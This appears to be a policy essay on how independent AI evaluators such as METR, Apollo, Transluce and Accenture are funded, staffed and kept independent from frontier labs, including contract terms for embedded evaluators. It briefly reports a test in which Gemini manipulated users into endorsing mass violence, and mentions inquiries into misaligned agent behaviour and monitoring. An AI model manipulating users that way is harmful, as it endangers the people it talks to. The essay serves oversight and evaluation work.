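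Engineers could therefore be most useful as supervisors of agents. In the cyberattack evaluation, one engineer might have agents build thirty networks over a weekend, then spend the week trying to break the tests, reading surprising transcripts and rerunning anything that looked wrong. The senior evaluator would still choose the threat and sign the conclusion, but would have more confidence in the numbers. It is not known how many agents one engineer can supervise before careless work gets through, and that limit may matter more for staffing than the agents' coding speed.

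A buyer who ran the consultancy trial today would learn more by asking candidate teams to review failed work than by asking them to write the same program. Most of the 16 failed attempts by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 consist of tidy code and a coherent report about an experiment that never finished. The buyer could give each team one of these, along with the logs, and ask whether the client should believe the report.

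## Who pays, and whether the evaluators would be independent

An engineer who notices that a lab's report is wrong also has to be free to publish the finding. Funders can discourage this by not renewing the contract or by not funding work on awkward questions. The money could come from donors, the lab under examination, a pool that all the labs pay into, or a government. Laws that require audits create demand for evaluators, but the lab usually still pays.

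### What an investigation costs

Engineers' salaries may be a small part of the cost. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (MINT Research, 2026) reports that the investigators of the Hugging Face incident spent six days at OpenAI's offices and used about $400,000 worth of AI models. METR's October 2026 proposal for an alignment assessment estimated that a two-month inquiry would cost over $10 million. Six people at METR's top salary would cost about $500,000 over two months, or a twentieth of that. Most of the rest would presumably go to computing. At the Hugging Face inquiry's daily rate, two months of model use would cost about $4 million even with no days off, so METR seems to expect much heavier use.

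This is a large sum for a non-profit. METR wrote in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026, so one two-month inquiry would cost as much as funding two of those lines for a year. It would also cost more than sixteen times Brundage and colleagues' highest estimate for an AAL-1 audit. That estimate may prove too low if auditors come to rely on AI this heavily.

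If computing costs much more than staff, a funder who can afford a large inquiry can easily afford more engineers. Doubling the team from six to twelve would add only about 5% to the cost of the inquiry. But a foundation that pays for twelve engineers and no computing may leave them unable to read most of the evidence.

The lab is the obvious source of computing, because it can run its own models for less than it charges customers and may not let confidential transcripts leave its systems. Labs therefore often subsidise computing for evaluators who refuse their money. METR doesn't accept donations from employees of frontier labs or at their direction, but the labs have given it access and tokens for its evaluations and research. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts free model use from six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

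Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that tokens are the labs' main product and are worth millions of dollars. An evaluator can't pay its staff in tokens, so a lab that withdrew them would stop a project, but no one would lose their salary. The objection becomes stronger, though, as computing takes up more of the budget. In a $10 million inquiry, a lab that supplied the computing might cover 95% of the cost. The lab could reduce the pressure on the evaluator by promising, before the inquiry starts, a fixed allowance that it can't cut after seeing the early findings.

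### Donations

Donors support most of the non-profit evaluators. METR raised $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026 to pay for risk assessments, incident investigations, tests of monitoring systems and studies of what models can do on their own, according to its *Updates*. If METR spent all of it on inquiries costing $10 million each, it could fund seven.

Donors can fund work that no customer would buy, including work that a government is supposed to do. The EU AI Office has to enforce safety standards but lacks the capacity, according to Founders Pledge, a charity that entrepreneurs donate through. Founders Pledge describes a $500,000 grant to FAR.AI, a non-profit that is developing tests of manipulation for a consortium set up by the Office. In an earlier FAR.AI test, Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused the same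 request when someone made it directly. Google then built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

Donors mostly influence what evaluators test. A foundation that worries about AI escaping human control will pay for different tests than one that worries about fraud. An evaluator may also depend heavily on one donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, far larger than the foundation's earlier grants. The recipient of such a grant might hesitate to publish something it fears would upset the donor, even if the donor would never object.

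### Payment by the lab

Fees from the lab are the easiest funding to arrange. Anthropic pays directly for Accenture's embedded evaluators. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic's announcement of the partnership said the money should come from pooled or government funding, and that Anthropic was paying because neither existed yet. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting this, but the admission doesn't make the present arrangement any more independent. Anthropic could back it up by promising to redirect its payments to a pool as soon as one opens.

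Evaluators know that embarrassing a paying client may lose them the next contract, so a lab doesn't have to ask for a softer report. Payment also affects which questions the lab asks. In a July essay summarised by MINT Research, Apollo Research argued that labs investigate their training runs mainly to fix problems with capability and usability. The labs' own engineers are better placed than outsiders to find those problems. Labs have the least reason to examine the cases that most need an outsider, so a lab that pays only for evaluations it finds useful will have too few of those cases evaluated.

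A recent agreement between Goodfire and OpenAI resembles this kind of purchase. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and the main readers of its work will be OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work could well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public has less reason to treat it as an outside check.

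Refusing payment doesn't guarantee a public finding either. In a pilot published in August, AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure computing environment that kept the test questions hidden from Google and the model's weights hidden from AVERI. AVERI took no money for the work, but its report to Google was confidential, and the partners published the method without the model's score.

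Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI, has suggested a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select". The lab would pay for the evaluation, and someone else would choose the evaluator. The evaluator would have less reason to please the lab, though it might still want to please whoever assigns the work. Brundage is most confident that the field needs some explicit policy. Without one, he expects it to drift towards weak standards and funding from the companies under audit, and he cites financial auditing as a warning.

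### Pools, levies and government budgets

Brundage has also raised the idea of pooled industry funding, one of the two options Anthropic says it would prefer. If the six companies in the White House accord each paid in $20 million a year, the pool could fund two $10 million inquiries at every company. A single lab that disliked a report couldn't cut off the evaluator's income.

But the labs share some interests, such as avoiding findings that would lead to stricter laws. If their representatives controlled the budget, they could cut funding for a whole line of research without singling out any evaluator. A lab could also leave a voluntary pool after a bad report. Fixed contributions for several years and a board without a lab majority would help reduce these risks.

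A levy is a pool that labs must pay into. Gyges quotes Amodei comparing embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US banking regulator, covers its costs with fees on the banks it supervises. The Illinois law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise $500,000 from a company at that threshold, enough for an AAL-1 audit. A $10 million inquiry would take 2% of that company's revenue, but a much smaller share of a larger company's. The labs couldn't stop paying, although they could lobby for a lower rate.

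A government can also pay from its general budget, as Britain does for its AI Security Institute. A draft bill would give CAISI $100 million a year, enough for at most ten two-month inquiries if CAISI did nothing else. Public evaluators' salaries don't depend on a lab's goodwill, but they do depend on the support of politicians, who may cut the budget or want the country's AI companies to beat foreign rivals. A levy paid directly to the evaluating body would give it some protection from both the labs and annual budget decisions.

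### Audits that the law requires

Mandatory audits let evaluators expect steady work and hire for it. Large developers in Illinois will have to be audited every year and publish a summary, so they can't respond to criticism by giving up audits. A consultancy that considers a single safety project too small might train a team if it expected to sell the same audit every year.

But a lab that has to buy an audit can still look for the most lenient auditor. If it needs only a published summary, a thorough firm and a careless one may seem to offer the same product, and the careless one will be cheaper. Licensing would discourage auditors from competing this way, provided the regulator sometimes repeats their work and can revoke their licences. The FRONTIER Act's system, in which CAISI licenses organisations, could allow this. Combining a legal duty with Brundage's rule would go further, because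 the lab could then neither refuse the audit nor choose the auditor.

### Minimum conditions for embedded evaluators

An evaluator with independent funding can still sign a contract that lets the lab decide what the evaluator sees and publishes. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, which sets standards for outside evaluation, describes what a credible contract should contain. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It appeared on 18 September, the day Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership.

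The letter sets five conditions. Evaluators should control what they write. Labs should not own them, do other significant business with them or make any payment depend on their findings. Each lab should admit several organisations with different expertise and let them disagree in public. Evaluators should be open about their methods and terms, and able to speak directly to the lab's board. They need protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report. Their access should match that of senior employees who assess the same risks.

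The letter allows a lab to pay its evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, but it rules out any firm that has a large commercial relationship with the lab. Several signatories run or work for evaluators that would compete with such firms, so they stand to gain from this condition. It is still sensible, and accountants face similar limits on selling other services to the companies they audit.

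### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Under Anthropic's published criteria, evaluators should understand how tests of frontier models can go wrong, and should neither hold shares in the company they examine nor depend on it financially or operationally. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the six METR staff embedded at Anthropic can publish their conclusions without a veto. Anthropic can remove any non-public information from what they publish, but METR may say that it has done so and whether a finding depended on the missing material.

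METR's October study tested these terms. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from it, but METR could still share its main conclusions about risk freely. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, because evidence about how AI speeds up research might well help a competitor. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what the missing evidence showed.

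METR has also disagreed publicly with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published this while it had staff in Anthropic's offices, which is some evidence that those staff can resist pressure. But METR did accept the company's more important conclusion, and nobody can tell whether a reviewer with fewer ties would have been harsher.

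OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners but says the agreements fall short of that pledge. The table compares two of the agreements with METR's position at Anthropic and with the letter's minimum conditions.

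| Term | Minimum condition | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Not specified | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks; OpenAI must approve the staff |
| Access | Equal to that of senior staff who assess similar risks | Close to an employee's | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
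| What the lab can remove | Only what protects critical interests, such as security and privacy | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| What evaluators can say about the limits | Their access, methods and terms | Whether redactions affected a finding | How redactions affect the conclusions | What access they requested and whether they got it |

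Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI pays for the computing. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not "employee-like". Transluce may not publish results about internal models, which is the largest departure from the letter's conditions. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and that model may be more capable than anything the public can use. Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone above the company's managers will at least see them. It plans a broader assessment in early 2027.

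Apollo has a different restriction, which is that it can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects employees from having a careless remark treated as company policy. But if Chiodo is right that auditors need access to people above all, the rule restricts their most useful evidence. Apollo is allowed to report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes the right to explain such limits as essential to the agreement.

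The lab can also limit an inquiry by agreeing its scope in advance. The terms of the Hugging Face investigation excluded how the agents' behaviour arose during training. OpenAI's new agreement with METR partly fills this gap. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and can set its own priorities within that run.

All these evaluators are at the labs by invitation. Gyges points out that Anthropic could remove METR, whereas a bank can't remove its government supervisor. Publicity gives METR some protection, since expelling it after a critical report would embarrass Anthropic. But a lab could more quietly let an agreement expire or delay the next request for access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings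 have little influence on the company's decisions.

### Accenture's business with the labs

Accenture would fail the letter's test of independence. Stanciuc describes it as Anthropic's largest Claude Code customer. The two companies also have a joint business group that helps other firms adopt Claude, as Anthropic announced in December 2025. If Accenture's evaluators published a serious fault in Claude, their colleagues would find it harder to sell Claude-based services. An evaluator might avoid this without lying, by describing a result as inconclusive or leaving a worrying lead until the next assessment.

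Accenture's size partly protects its independence from Anthropic. If Accenture received everything Anthropic expects to invest, that would be about $200 million a year, or about $260 for each of its roughly 780,000 employees. Accenture would also risk the trust of other clients who rely on its judgement if it hid a fault. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports that Accenture announced a similar agreement with OpenAI days before the one with Anthropic. Accenture therefore doesn't depend on Anthropic alone, but because it sells both companies' models, it has an interest in the whole industry's reputation.

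The defence is weaker for Faculty, which leads the work. It had a little over 400 staff when Accenture bought it, so $200 million a year would be about $500,000 per person. Its managers could come to depend on the contract even if Accenture as a whole does not. Accenture could reduce the problem by keeping Faculty's pay and promotions separate from sales of Claude, and by publishing the terms on which its evaluators can report.

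### METR's friends and funders

METR has fewer commercial ties to the labs but more social ones. In a disclosure that Gyges quotes, METR says that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants, who can't audit close friends or former partners. The argument is strongest for the people who examine a lab. METR could assign people without such ties, but with about 35 employees it has few to choose from.

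Gyges also traces METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, which funded the organisation METR separated from in 2023 and whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. METR has mostly ended its financial relationship with Coefficient Giving, but it recently received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving paid for. Gyges suspects that this money was always meant for METR but admits there is no proof.

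Bass (2026), in a hostile post on X, goes further and says METR is on Anthropic's payroll. By his own calculations, a foundation that supports much of the field holds Anthropic shares whose value rose from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. He argues that METR needs the company to survive. The payroll claim is wrong, since METR takes no cash from Anthropic, but the underlying concern is reasonable. If a donor's wealth depends on one lab, a report that damaged the lab could also reduce the donor's future grants. The donor could remove the conflict by selling the shares.

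Critics often blame these connections on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has drawn many people into AI safety. They object to both the shared donors and friends and the shared beliefs. Bass calls the result an "ideological monoculture". Evaluators who learned about AI risk from the same people as a lab's safety team did may overlook the same dangers, even if no one has a financial interest.

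METR's defenders can reply that people who fear an AI catastrophe have a strong reason to evaluate labs strictly. METR also discloses its ties and has contradicted Anthropic in print. This is fairly good evidence that METR doesn't hide what it finds, but it is less reassuring about problems METR might never think to look for. The letter's condition that labs should admit several organisations with different viewpoints better addresses that concern.

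Evaluators can also gradually adopt the outlook of the people they are supposed to check, a risk Chiodo calls cultural capture. After six months in a lab's offices, an evaluator may start to think a rushed safety test is normal because everyone nearby does. The access to staff that Chiodo wants for auditors makes this more likely. An evaluation organization could rotate its embedded staff and have colleagues who have never worked at the lab review their conclusions. METR could do this with the 29 or so employees who aren't at Anthropic, though many of them know people there.

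### Whether recruits from outside would be more independent

An engineer who leaves a bank to join an evaluator probably has no friends on Anthropic's safety team and has never had a grant from Coefficient Giving. Recruiting such people would answer much of the complaint about effective altruism. They would also know how AI fails in ordinary businesses and might question assumptions widely shared in AI safety.

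The engineers' other conflicts of interest depend on how the evaluator recruits them. An engineer who resigns from a consultancy to join METR leaves the firm's commercial interests behind. If the consultancy instead lends the engineer to METR for two months, they will return to a manager who may be selling the lab's products. Lending therefore requires the least commitment from engineers but also protects their independence the least. A small consultancy with no AI labs as clients would be an exception, but a successful first project could lead a lab to offer it work and create the same conflict.

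Newcomers may also want a job at the lab, especially if they took up evaluation for interesting work and good pay and have no strong views on AI risk. An evaluator could require its staff to wait a year before joining a company they have examined, but it would then have to pay more to attract people. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, an engineer from any background may own some, so evaluators also need to ask recruits about their investments.

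An outsider who stays in the field will eventually make friends there, as METR's staff did. A mixed team is probably safer than one made up entirely of newcomers or of people who have known each other for years. METR and Accenture now both work at Anthropic and have quite different conflicts of interest. Anthropic could ask each to assess the same safety claim and finish its report before seeing the other's, then publish both reports.
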